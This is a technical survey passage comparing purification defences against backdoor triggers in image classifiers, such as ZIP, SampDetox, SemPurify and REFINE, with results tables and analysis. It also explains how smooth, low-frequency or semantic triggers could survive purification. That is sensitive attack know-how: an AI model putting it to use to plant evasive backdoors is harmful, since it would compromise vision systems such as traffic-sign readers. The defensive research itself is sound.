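With these settings, one picture takes nearly 50 queries to the suspect model. The first stage of BDFirewall, by Li and colleagues, doesn't query the model at all, so it doesn't matter how strongly the trigger influences the prediction. They paste random patches onto clean pictures and train one network to mark the parts that don't belong and another to fill them in. But the trigger has to look out of place, unlike a pair of sunglasses on a face.

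### BDMAE's results on local triggers

On CIFAR-10, with square triggers of one to nine pixels, the larger version of BDMAE reduced the ASR from 99% to about 1%, and the PA was 91.1%. On faces with small icons as triggers, it reduced the ASR to 2.2%, and the PA was 91.8%.

Input-dependent triggers made of coloured curves and fragments were harder to defend against. The smaller version of BDMAE left an attack success rate of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% on traffic signs. Februus did worse on CIFAR-10.

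Scattered triggers weaken the label score in particular. If any surviving fragment can set off the backdoor, a trial is informative only when it hides every fragment. That happens in about 31% of trials for a trigger spread over four tiles, and in about 5% for one spread over ten. Sun and colleagues found that the label score alone became less effective as the trigger grew. The image score is meant to compensate, since a large trigger is easier to see.

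For small triggers on large photographs, however, the image score made the defence worse. In a test with 50 ImageNet classes and a trigger of two by two pixels, using the image score alone left an ASR of 52.9%, while using the label score alone left 0.3%. Using both left 0.5% but reduced CA from 76.5% to 72.7%.

Sun and colleagues report that the attack success rate of a "Blended" trigger on ten ImageNet classes fell from 68.4% to between 14.3% and 17.3%. This result is easy to misread because their trigger was a faint patch of noise, 15 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner, while in most papers "Blended" means an overlay across the whole picture.

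### When there is no region to find

A real overlay, such as a cartoon blended faintly into every pixel, leaves a little of itself in each of the 196 tiles, so no tile stands out from its neighbours. When BDMAE hides 147 tiles, the other 49 still contain the overlay, and the autoencoder may even continue the pattern into the gaps. Even if BDMAE flagged every tile as suspicious, it would repaint at most a quarter of them. At least 147 tiles would reach the suspect model unchanged, so the output would look excellent but still contain most of the overlay.

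Sun and colleagues acknowledged that BDMAE is for local triggers, and suggested transforming the whole image first if the trigger might cover all of it. *REFINE* reports tests of BDMAE without that step on CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR before → after | CIFAR-10: CA before → after | ImageNet: ASR before → after | ImageNet: CA before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% → 3.2% | 91.2% → 89.5% | 99.6% → 3.5% | 65.4% → 53.6% |
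| Overlay | 100% → 84.8% | 91.0% → 89.1% | 98.9% → 96.1% | 66.2% → 54.8% |
| Warp | 99.97% → 99.92% | 91.2% → 87.5% | 98.8% → 94.8% | 67.1% → 52.1% |
| Rotation | 100% → 100% | 92.5% → 91.7% | 100% → 100% | 67.8% → 58.9% |

The patch is the only trigger of the four with a location, and the only one that BDMAE removed.

Februus has the same weakness. In *BEAGLE* (2023), Cheng, Tao and colleagues compared it with their own method, which separates a triggered picture into a clean picture and a trigger. Across a mixture of patch and whole-image triggers, the suspect models correctly classified 38% of the pictures cleaned by Februus and 100% of those cleaned by BEAGLE. The comparison favours BEAGLE because it learns from ten triggered examples and is given the target label, whereas Februus processes one picture at a time.

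For the warp and another nearly invisible trigger, Februus's pictures were closer to the clean originals than BEAGLE's, but the models still misclassified many of them. Cheng and colleagues blame the repainting, which they say produced unfaithful pictures. Leftover trigger would also cause misclassifications, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, similarity to the original didn't reliably indicate whether the purified picture was safe.

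These methods can fail even when the trigger has a clear location. Februus and BDMAE's label score both assume that the trigger dominates the prediction, which is less true of a source-specific backdoor. Both methods also assume that what the trigger covered can be inferred from its surroundings. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note to cover a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still reduced the ASR to 1.9%, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because too little of the sign was left for the generator to reconstruct the right one.

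### What the assumptions buy

These assumptions let the defender leave most of a clean picture unchanged, so the generative model can't degrade those parts. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE reduced CA by less than one percentage point in Sun and colleagues' tests of square triggers, and Februus reduced it by at most 1.7 points in Doan and colleagues' main experiments.

The advantage depends on the mask staying small when there is no trigger, which it doesn't always do. On 100 ImageNet classes, the larger version of BDMAE reduced CA from 82.3% to 69.5%, and *REFINE* found losses of 9 to 15 points in the tests above. Sun and colleagues trace part of the problem to the image score. Large photographs contain fine detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce, so harmless tiles look suspicious. *REFINE* found that hiding more of each picture lowers ASR but also lowers CA.

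Overlay and warp triggers alter the whole image, so the defender has no safe pixels to copy. Li and colleagues found their patch-removal stage ineffective against overlays and added separate stages that process the whole image. Several of the purifiers that Yu and colleagues compared with BDMAE in 2026 also work without searching for a region, using a generative model to redraw the entire image.

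## Regenerating the whole input

A purifier that redraws the whole picture doesn't have to find the trigger first. But the generative model still needs some information from the input picture, or it would draw something unrelated. The main design decision is how much information to give it, since too much may let it redraw the trigger along with the content, while too little may make it change the content, such as turning a cat into a dog.

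Autoencoders limit the information by compressing the picture into a short code, from which the decoder rebuilds it. Training on clean pictures makes the code good at recording their common features, so most of an unusual feature, such as a white square in the corner, should disappear. Fine detail also disappears, and a code long enough to keep it can also carry the trigger. The defender also needs plenty of suitable clean pictures for training. Most recent purifiers instead use diffusion models, which produce much sharper pictures and which a defender can often download already trained.

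### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. Its designers take ordinary pictures, add random noise in many small steps (often 1,000), and train the network to estimate the noise in the result. If step i adds noise of variance βᵢ, a single formula gives the picture after t steps:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t)

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is standard random noise. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture fades while the noise gets stronger. Generation runs the steps backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Starting from pure noise produces an invented picture, while starting from a partly noisy version of x₀ produces something close to x₀.

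The simplest diffusion purifier adds noise to the input image up to some step t and then removes it. The noise is meant to obscure the trigger. Because the denoising network was trained on images without the trigger, it should then restore familiar features such as fur, leaves and faces, but not the trigger.

The formula shows how far the noise can do its part. If the trigger adds p to the picture, the clean and triggered versions differ by only √ᾱ_t · p after t steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two random distributions apart, is then

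ᾱ_t ‖p‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared changes. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, used this expression to prove that every extra step of noise brings the two versions closer together.

The amount of noise needed depends heavily on the trigger. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 values, which diffusion models usually scale to between −1 and 1. A white patch of three by three pixels on a mid-grey background changes 27 of those values by 1, so ‖p‖² is 27. A faint overlay that changes all of them by 0.02 has a ‖p‖² of about 1.2. When ᾱ_t is 0.5, the divergence is 13.5 for the patch and 0.6 for the overlay, so the patch is still easy to detect but the overlay is not. Reducing the patch's divergence to 0.6 takes an ᾱ_t of about 0.04, which makes the noise nearly five times as strong as what remains of the picture.

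The same formula applies to any difference between two pictures, including the difference between a cat and a dog. Noise strong enough to hide a bold trigger therefore also hides much of the content.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested DiffPure, a noise-and-denoise method designed for adversarial examples, on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Against a nine-by-nine-pixel patch, the attack success rate fell only from 94.5% to 91.4%, while clean accuracy fell by six points. Against an overlay of random noise, the attack success rate fell to 43.8%.

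### ZIP

Shi and colleagues' own method, ZIP, blurs the received picture and then uses a diffusion model to supply the detail that the blur removed. The blur divides the picture into small blocks and replaces each with its average. Write A for this operation, and A† for copying each average back to every pixel of its block. Any picture then splits exactly into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

where I leaves a picture unchanged. Suppose a block has four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first part is 25, 25, 25, 25 and the second is −15, −5, 5, 15. Blurring keeps the first part and discards the second.

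ZIP takes the blurred part of its output from the received picture and the fine detail from a diffusion model. It starts from pure noise, and at each denoising step it replaces the blurred part of the current picture with the blurred received picture, plus a matching amount of noise. The model can generate any detail that leaves the block averages unchanged.

Ideally, those averages would come from the clean picture x, but the defender has only x + p. The correct constraint on the purified picture x₀ is

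x₀ = A†A(x + p) − A†Ap + (I − A†A)x₀

Because the defender doesn't know p, ZIP leaves out the middle term. Shi and colleagues show that the result is the ideal picture plus A†Ap, which is a blurred copy of the trigger, and an error that averages to zero within each block. How much of the trigger remains depends on its texture. A pattern of fine light and dark dots nearly cancels out within each block, but a patch that brightens a whole block evenly keeps its full strength.

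ZIP therefore gradually relaxes the constraint during denoising. At each step it mixes the constrained picture, with weight 1 − ᾱ_t^λ, and the model's unconstrained picture, with weight ᾱ_t^λ. Since ᾱ_t is close to 0 at the start of denoising and close to 1 at the end, the constraint fixes the broad layout but has almost no effect on the last steps. A larger λ keeps the constraint strong for longer.

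The next table shows how much each component contributes on Imagenette. DDNM, an image-restoration method, imposes much the same constraint but doesn't relax it.

| Purifier | Patch: CA | Patch: ASR | Patch: PA | Noise overlay: CA | Noise overlay: ASR | Noise overlay: PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 94.5% | 15.0% | 86.1% | 99.9% | 10.2% |
| DiffPure | 78.9% | 91.4% | 18.1% | 80.6% | 43.8% | 56.7% |
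| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.1% | 10.2% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Blur, then DDNM | 84.6% | 9.1% | 82.2% | 85.4% | 93.4% | 15.5% |
| ZIP | 84.1% | 7.6% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 8.4% | 78.4% |

Blurring accounts for most of the defence's effect against the patch trigger. Against the overlay trigger, DDNM preserved clean images best but also restored the trigger, so relaxing the constraint appears to be essential for that attack. Relaxing it lowers clean accuracy by about four percentage points.

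ZIP is meant for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but Shi and colleagues adjusted its settings for each attack. They set λ to 2 for the overlay and 10 for patches, and the Imagenette results above use a blur of two pixels for the patch and four for the overlay. The choice of blur makes little difference to the patch, but the two-pixel blur left the overlay with an ASR of 26.1%. An eight-pixel blur reduced CA to between 71% and 77% across three attacks, and gave a higher ASR than the four-pixel blur for two of them. Converting to greyscale instead of blurring left the overlay's ASR at 99.4%.

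### SampDetox

Yang and colleagues kept the noise but varied its strength across the picture. They first added increasing amounts of noise to triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, 200 for each of ten attacks, until the suspect model stopped giving the target label. They also measured how much each trigger had changed the picture's structure. Hard-to-see triggers failed after a little noise, while those that withstood heavy noise were conspicuous. This suggested using light noise everywhere and heavy noise only where something looks out of place.

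SampDetox first adds 20 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps of noise to the whole picture and removes them. It then compares the result with the input picture, block by block. The denoiser should restore ordinary regions almost exactly but change an unfamiliar pattern, so a large difference points to a trigger. SampDetox then adds up to 120 steps of noise to each pixel, with more where the difference is larger, and denoises the picture again. During this second denoising, a pixel with 50 steps of noise stays unchanged until the process reaches step 50.

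SampDetox adds little noise. With the standard version of its noise schedule, 20 steps add random variation of about 2% of the brightness range, and 120 steps add about 10%.

The theorem about noise can't explain why so little noise is enough. After 20 steps, ᾱ_t is still about 0.998, and the divergence for the faint overlay in the earlier example is about 350, so the noise hides almost nothing. The explanation must lie in the denoiser, which may smooth the trigger away, or in the suspect model, which may respond only to a fairly exact copy of the trigger.

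On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone was enough for five hard-to-see triggers, including a cartoon overlay and a warp. But ASR was still 92.3% for wavy stripes across the picture and 46.9% for a picture of an apple. Adding the second stage lowered these to 11.0% and 1.9%, though PA for the stripes was still only 65.1%.

Adding more noise helps only up to a point. Raising the first stage from 5 to 20 steps lowered average ASR on the hard-to-see triggers from 27.6% to 1.7%. Doubling it to 40 steps left ASR the same but reduced CA from 90.7% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 and 120 steps based on the same ten attacks they use for their main results, so those results are probably slightly inflated.

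The diffusion model also has to suit the task. In a test on faces with a patch trigger, CA was 94.4% without a defence and 92.1% after SampDetox with a diffusion model trained on faces. With one trained on ImageNet, CA fell to 55.5%. Further training that model on faces raised CA to 88.6%. ASR was below 2% with all three diffusion models.

SampDetox did much worse when the triggers were natural images. Against an attack that joins two ordinary pictures, ASR fell from 90.2% to 37.3%, and PA reached only 38.5%. Yang and colleagues point out that the diffusion model has learned such content and will restore it.

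### DataElixir

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) originally designed *DataElixir* to clean a poisoned training set, so that the owner can train a new model without a backdoor. It needs a diffusion model and the predictions of a model trained on the poisoned data.

DataElixir puts each picture through five rounds of noising and denoising, with 150 denoising steps per round. It saves the pictures from the last ten steps of each round and has the backdoored model label all 50. A clean picture should keep its label throughout, while a triggered one should start with the target label and switch to its true label once the trigger is gone. For suspicious pictures with the target label, DataElixir picks a replacement from the 50 that is fairly different from the original, because a large difference suggests that the trigger is gone.

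On CIFAR-10, models trained on the cleaned data had an average ASR of 1.5% and a CA of 93.4%. Zhou and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained on poisoned pictures. When those pictures contained the same patch as the data to be cleaned, ASR was 99.8%. The same diffusion model still worked against four other triggers, with an ASR of at most 1.5%. This is good evidence that a diffusion model removes a trigger because the trigger was not in its training data. It also means defenders have to trust whoever trained the diffusion model.

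DataElixir was less effective against the newer attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), lowering ASR only from 98.3% to 78.3% on a version of CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 81.5% on a set of faces. A clean-label attack poisons pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. DataElixir recognises a poisoned picture by the change in its label when the trigger is removed, but the label of a clean-label picture may not change. This may partly explain the poor result, although DataElixir did cope with an older clean-label attack in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

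### SemPurify

Blurring removes information that the diffusion model then has to fill in. Yu and colleagues' method, SemPurify, gives the model extra information about the content to help it do this more accurately.

Before blurring the received picture, SemPurify runs an image-tagging network on it. The network produces tags, which are ordinary words for the objects and scene, and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers recording visual features in more detail. SemPurify then gives a text-to-image diffusion model the blurred picture for the layout, the tags as a text prompt, and the embedding through additional connections inside the model. Yu and colleagues used a restoration model that other researchers had already trained, and didn't adapt it to any of the test sets.

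The extra information comes from the unblurred picture, so it could in principle carry the trigger past the blur. In one example, a patch on a photograph of a church made the suspect model answer "dog". The patch also changed the tags slightly, but the new ones were "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. If the defender is right to trust the tagging network, it has no backdoor for the patch to activate.

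An experiment on Imagenette tested the two kinds of information separately. With tags alone, ASR was below 0.4% for each of four triggers, but CA was only between 57% and 71%. Both results would be expected when an image is redrawn largely from a list of words, which can hardly carry a pattern of pixels but also omits most of the scene's appearance. With the embedding alone, ASR was at most 7.0% for the same triggers, and CA was between 73% and 84%.

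Combining tags and embedding helped most against a cartoon overlay, where PA rose from 72.6% with the embedding alone to 77.7%. It made no real difference against a patch, and against a warp it lowered PA from 82.7% to 76.9%. But Yu and colleagues report 82.3% in their main comparison for what seems to be the same warp test of the full method, so either that figure or the 76.9% may be wrong.

### Comparing the purifiers

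Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with older purifiers on three sets of pictures. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers with 5% of the training pictures poisoned, using five attacks: a small patch, a version of the patch trained to survive changes such as shrinking, an overlay of random noise, a cartoon overlay and a warp. All the purifiers had to work without inspecting the suspect model or using clean pictures from the task. The table gives averages over all five attacks for CIFAR-10, but only the noise overlay results for Imagenette. Yu and colleagues measured the times on 50 Imagenette pictures with a powerful data-centre graphics card.

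| Purifier | CIFAR-10: CA | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: PA | Imagenette, noise overlay: ASR | Imagenette, noise overlay: PA | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 99.8% | 10.3% | – |
| BDMAE | 88.3% | 40.3% | 45.9% | 57.0% | 29.6% | 0.2 |
| ZIP | 75.7% | 2.7% | 71.7% | 4.6% | 77.5% | 1.0 |
| DataElixir | 88.6% | 1.3% | 68.9% | 96.7% | 3.1% | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 78.1% | 0.9% | 74.5% | 97.7% | 1.9% | 12.2 |
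| SemPurify | 86.3% | 1.2% | 85.0% | 0.3% | 82.6% | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, four of the purifiers have an ASR below 3%, with SampDetox the lowest, but they differ clearly in PA. After SampDetox, roughly a quarter of the triggered pictures get a label that is neither the attacker's nor the right one, compared with about 14% after SemPurify. These errors matter because a misread road sign is dangerous even if the attacker didn't choose the wrong label.

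The cartoon overlay on Imagenette is a more extreme case. BDMAE, which looks for a suspicious region and repaints it, had the lowest ASR of all the methods, 0.7%, but its PA was 42.7%, so more than half of the triggered pictures still got a wrong label. SemPurify had a higher ASR, 6.1%, but a PA of 77.7%.

Averages can hide a defence's failures, as they do for the noise overlay on Imagenette. SampDetox and DataElixir both reduced ASR to below 1% for this kind of trigger on CIFAR-10, but barely reduced it on Imagenette's larger photographs. DataElixir's CA on Imagenette was the same as with no defence, which suggests that its detection step flagged hardly any pictures and left the rest unpurified. Yu and colleagues show an example in which the overlay's noise is still visible after purification by SampDetox. ZIP and SemPurify may have done better because they blur the picture first, and averaging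 neighbouring pixels cancels much of a random pattern. This doesn't explain why SampDetox and DataElixir succeeded on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

SampDetox's accuracy on traffic signs depends heavily on how its diffusion model was trained. In Yu and colleagues' tests, its average CA on German traffic signs was 51.9%. Yang and colleagues, who designed SampDetox, tested it on the same dataset with a different classifier, and CA was above 92% for all ten attacks. They had loaded a separate diffusion model for each dataset, whereas Yu and colleagues did not allow the defence any clean data. Both choices are fair. A defender with a good diffusion model of traffic signs can use SampDetox, but one with only a general-purpose model probably shouldn't. SemPurify's average CA on the signs was 90.8%, about seven points below that of the undefended model.

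Published times vary even more. Yang and colleagues reported that SampDetox takes 0.5 seconds per picture on small images, or 0.07 seconds with a sampler that skips most of the denoising steps. Miah and Bi measured about six seconds on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues measured 12 seconds on larger pictures. SemPurify takes half a second, which is acceptable for sorting photographs but slow for a moving car. It also needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any of the other purifiers.

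To cut the time, the last stage of Li and colleagues' BDFirewall adds a little noise and removes it in a single denoising step, which is meant to destroy faint triggers. For overlays, an earlier stage uses a network trained to remove the picture's content as if it were noise. This leaves an estimate of the overlay, which the defence subtracts from the received picture. Li and colleagues report speeds up to 111 times those of competing methods. Yu and colleagues left BDFirewall out of their comparison because it needs clean pictures from the task.

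SemPurify has the best PA in most of these tests, but its designers ran them, and the paper's main text reports no attack designed with the purifier in mind. An attacker who knew about SemPurify could look for a trigger that survives the blur or influences the embedding, and the published results don't show how hard that would be.

### REFINE: changing what the labels mean

The purifiers described so far all have to produce a picture of a cat that the suspect model still classifies as a cat. *REFINE* drops this requirement. The defender fixes a new meaning for each of the model's labels, so that "truck" might now mean "cat", and then trains an autoencoder to turn pictures of cats into images that the suspect model classifies as "truck". The purified picture no longer has to resemble the original, so the autoencoder can change it drastically, and few triggers should survive.

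*REFINE* motivates this with a theorem about the features that the suspect model extracts just before it chooses a label. For a model with K labels,

average change in the model's output ≤ 2α√K · W₁

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the features before and after purification, or roughly how far one cloud of points would have to move to become the other. The factor α depends on how closely the purified picture is tied to the original. If purification hardly moves the features of triggered pictures, it can hardly change their labels. *REFINE* concludes that ordinary purifiers must choose between keeping the features, which also protects the backdoor, and moving them, which damages accuracy.

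The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the bound applies separately to clean and triggered pictures. It does not rule out a purifier that moves the features of triggered pictures a long way and leaves those of clean pictures unchanged. Such a purifier is difficult to find without knowing the trigger.

Changing the labels can also make ASR misleading. If a trigger survives the autoencoder and the suspect model outputs the target label, "bird", the defender's table translates it into another label, such as "ship". The attack would then count as a failure even though the backdoor had worked on every picture, and only PA would show the problem.

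Training the autoencoder requires sending error signals back through the suspect model, so the defender needs a copy of the model, not just use of it through an online service. The defender also needs clean, unlabelled pictures from the same distribution as the model's training data. The suspect model's own predictions on the untransformed pictures presumably serve as labels.

### Lite-BD: shrinking and enlarging

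Lite-BD, by Miah and Bi, does not use diffusion models. They first compared ten simple ways to distort a picture and undo the distortion, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and five attacks. Shrinking the picture to half size and enlarging it again lowered ASR the most, and blurring then sharpening it came second. Lite-BD therefore shrinks the picture by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which is trained to add plausible detail to small pictures.

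The method then runs the new picture through the suspect model. If the label has changed, Lite-BD assumes that the trigger is gone and keeps the new picture. If not, it splits the picture into frequency bands, from broad shading to fine texture, then removes one band at a time and runs each version through the model. Of the versions that change the label, it keeps the one with the highest band removed, since fine texture usually matters least to the content. If none does, it treats the picture as clean and returns the original.

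This requires only labels, which an online service provides. But Lite-BD keeps the altered version of a picture only when the label changes, and if the model already labels a clean picture correctly, any change is a mistake. On traffic signs with a warp backdoor, CA fell from 94.9% to 61.3% with one super-resolution network and to 74.4% with another.

The frequency step is useful against triggers that survive shrinking. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, shrinking and enlarging alone left an ASR of 95.3% for wavy stripes and 94.4% for a smooth, low-frequency pattern. Adding the frequency step reduced these to 22.6% and 11.1%. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the better version of Lite-BD had an ASR of 7.2% and a PA of 82.1%, compared with 40.4% and 51.2% for ZIP and 29.4% and 49.8% for SampDetox. Lite-BD took about 0.05 seconds per picture. It did less well on traffic signs, where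 a patch still had an ASR of 54.4%, compared with 24.2% after SampDetox.

The averages for ZIP and SampDetox are far worse than in the studies described above, partly because the patch was larger. Miah and Bi used a six-by-six-pixel patch on CIFAR-10. ASR stayed at 100% after ZIP and 98.8% after SampDetox, but fell to 2.4% after Lite-BD. In other teams' tests on CIFAR-10, with patches of two by two or three by three pixels, ASR was at most 7.2% after ZIP and 2.1% after SampDetox.

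Li and colleagues had predicted that SampDetox would apply too little noise to small patches, because these barely affect a picture's overall structure. In these tests, however, SampDetox removed the small patches but not the larger one. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may have redrawn the larger patch.

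## Why a regenerated input can still set off the backdoor

A diffusion model can redraw a trigger because the purifier receives only the triggered picture T(x), not the clean picture x. Whatever it copies from T(x) to preserve the content, whether pixels, block averages or an embedding, can carry part of the trigger.

In some cases no purifier could remove the trigger and still preserve clean pictures. Suppose adding a trigger to one picture produces exactly the image a camera would record of another scene. The purifier receives the same pixels either way, so if it preserves the genuine picture, it also preserves the triggered one. Few triggers are this extreme, but a weaker form of the conflict arises whenever a trigger resembles something that clean pictures contain.

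### Looking clean and being clean

A purified picture can look right to a person and score well on a similarity measure while the suspect model still responds to the remaining trigger. Yu and colleagues measured how closely purified pictures matched the originals. BDMAE, which repaints only suspicious tiles, did best in most settings. For pictures with a warp trigger, its structural similarity was 0.99, where 1 means identical. But judging by the published averages, the warp trigger's attack success rate on Imagenette after BDMAE was about 98%. Presumably BDMAE found little to repaint and returned the pictures almost unchanged.

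The noise overlay gave a similar result. SampDetox's output was closest to the original on LPIPS, a measure that compares pictures using a neural network's features. It scored 0.12, while SemPurify scored 0.20 (lower is closer). Yet on Imagenette the overlay still set off the backdoor almost every time after SampDetox and hardly ever after SemPurify.

High similarity isn't a reliable warning sign either, so a defender can't tell from such scores whether the backdoor will fire. Against a cartoon overlay, BDMAE again had the highest structural similarity, but the backdoor hardly ever fired on Imagenette.

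### A Gaussian example

An idealised denoiser shows why only some triggers survive. We give each picture a value along one direction in which pictures can differ, such as "lighter on the left, darker on the right". We assume that natural pictures' values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and that the trigger adds d to a picture's value. The purifier adds random noise of variance s, then uses v and s to estimate the original value as accurately as possible, without accounting for the trigger.

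For bell-shaped data, the best estimate has a simple form. *Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) states it as a theorem for diffusion models and identifies it as the Wiener filter, a classic tool of signal processing. With a mean of 0, it multiplies the noisy value by a constant:

purified value = v/(v + s) · (clean value + d + noise)

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the noise variance as a threshold. The denoiser keeps directions in which natural pictures vary much more than the noise, and suppresses those in which they vary much less. Suppose the trigger has size 2 and the backdoor fires if more than 1 remains. If the trigger lies along a direction the denoiser keeps, nearly all of it remains and the backdoor still fires.

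| Variance of natural pictures (v) | Noise (s) | Fraction kept | Trigger remaining | Backdoor fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 1 | 4% | 0.08 | No |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 0.4 | No |

In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, s equals (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. The first two rows therefore correspond to an ᾱ_t of 0.5, and the last to about 0.06.

More noise stops the trigger in the last row, but it also leaves only 20% of the genuine content, because the same fraction multiplies both. To bring a trigger of size d below a threshold c, the fraction that survives must be smaller than c/d. Stopping a trigger at twice the threshold therefore removes at least half the content along its direction, and stopping one at five times the threshold removes at least four fifths. This loss hardly matters where v is 0.04, because natural pictures have so little content there.

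Real purification differs from this model. Natural pictures don't follow a bell curve, and a trained denoiser isn't limited to multiplying each direction by a constant. It can use context to remove a white square from a corner without fading every white object. The suspect model doesn't apply a threshold along a single direction, and a warp has no fixed d because the change it makes depends on the picture.

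The purified picture in the last row also wouldn't necessarily look faded, because most diffusion purifiers draw a plausible picture at random instead of returning the best average estimate. In the Gaussian case, an ideal sampler leaves the same fraction of the trigger as that estimate does, but it fills in the missing variation with invented content, so the result has a natural amount of detail, much of it wrong.

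### Fidelity against removal

According to *ODPure*, purification at a fixed strength is either too weak to disable the backdoor or strong enough to destroy genuine edges and textures, which an object detector needs to place its boxes accurately.

In one experiment in *REFINE*, the purifier, an autoencoder, was trained only for accuracy and had to work with the suspect model's original labels. REFINE normally gives these labels new meanings so that the autoencoder can change pictures drastically.

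| Trigger | CA: no defence → autoencoder | ASR: no defence → autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.7% → 91.2% | 100% → 70.8% |
| Overlay | 91.1% → 90.6% | 98.8% → 75.3% |
| Warp | 91.1% → 91.0% | 99.98% → 99.5% |
| Rotation | 92.4% → 91.7% | 99.9% → 72.5% |
| Patch trained to survive shrinking | 93.6% → 92.9% | 100% → 1.6% |

Two other triggers had ASRs of 69.2% and 62.9% after the autoencoder. The patch designed to be robust (last row) was the only one to disappear, and it isn't obvious why.

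The training objective could explain the high ASRs more simply than the trade-off that *REFINE* attributes them to. The autoencoder saw only clean pictures during training, and its task was to keep the model's labels for them. Copying the input does this perfectly, and the training doesn't penalise copying a trigger as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every accurate purifier must preserve triggers. SemPurify disabled nearly all the triggers on CIFAR-10 and lost only about three points of CA.

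The kind of information a purifier copies from the input matters, as well as the amount. In Yu and colleagues' test with a cartoon overlay on Imagenette, adding tags to SemPurify's embedding raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 79.4%, while the attack success rate fell slightly. Tags such as "church" and "tower" help the generator restore the image's content but carry almost no information about the overlay's pixels.

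### Four routes to survival

A backdoor can remain active after regeneration in at least four ways. The trigger may lie along directions in which natural pictures vary a lot. It may be plausible content, such as an object or a style. The suspect model may respond to many patterns besides the planted trigger, including distorted versions of it. Or the generator may have learned the trigger from poisoned training data.

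The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Researchers have used actual purifiers to measure how well plausible content survives and what effect a poisoned generator has. For smooth triggers, much of the evidence comes from simple filters and some from generative purifiers. Researchers can still only infer that alternative triggers survive, because the main studies of them didn't put a purifier in front of the attacked model.

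### Smooth triggers

Frequency, the scale that runs from broad shading (low) to fine texture (high), makes the Gaussian example concrete. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that the spectrum of natural pictures falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Pictures with common triggers, including white squares and a Hello Kitty overlay, all contained unusually strong high frequencies. These triggers lie partly where v is small, so a purifier can remove them relatively easily.

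The standard noising formula in diffusion shrinks every frequency by the same factor, √ᾱ_t, and adds equally strong noise to all of them. High frequencies are lost first because they are weaker in natural pictures to begin with, so the denoiser is less likely to restore them. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains the removal of small patches slightly differently. It says that adding noise makes high frequencies decay faster, which isn't true of the standard formula.

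An attacker can therefore try a low-frequency trigger. *LADDER* (2024) compared triggered and clean images after JPEG compression and Gaussian blurring. Its low-frequency trigger was still easy to see in the frequency spectrum after both, while an ordinary patch survived the compression but not the blurring.

*Checkerboard* (2026) tests a trigger that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. On CIFAR-10, replacing each pixel with the average of its five-by-five neighbourhood reduced the attack success rate to 10.5%, but a coarser trigger, with squares two pixels wide, still succeeded 43.6% of the time. With stronger versions of the two triggers, the rates were 18.3% and 75.6%.

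*Checkerboard* attributes the gap to the coarse pattern's lower frequency, but the comparison doesn't isolate frequency, because the coarse version also used more poisoned training pictures. A five-by-five average reduces both patterns to one twenty-fifth of their strength, except near the picture's edges. The extra poisoning may explain the gap, or the network may be more sensitive to coarse patterns.

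The tests of generative purifiers described earlier give some direct evidence that smooth triggers can survive purification. Wavy stripes usually survived SampDetox's light first stage but seldom its heavier second one.

Some refinements of diffusion purification could make a trigger more likely to survive. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a defence against adversarial examples, which it finds damage high frequencies more than low ones. To preserve the content, the method copies low-frequency information from the received picture at every denoising step. If it were used against a backdoor, it would probably copy a low-frequency trigger too, although this is an inference from the design.

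However, a trigger in the low frequencies may not survive every purifier. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that resizing mainly changes high frequencies, while GridPure, a more advanced purifier, significantly alters low ones. The Gaussian example describes an optimal denoiser, and real purifiers can alter quite different frequencies.

### Triggers that are plausible content

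Semantic triggers, such as an unusual car colour, occur in some ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that such inputs must be rare, because the model can't give the same input both the correct label and the attacker's label. A generative model might treat a rare feature as an error and remove it, but this would also alter the ordinary inputs that contain it.

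Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. A purifier's generative model supplies such an assumption about what natural pictures look like, but it doesn't help against a trigger that fits that assumption.

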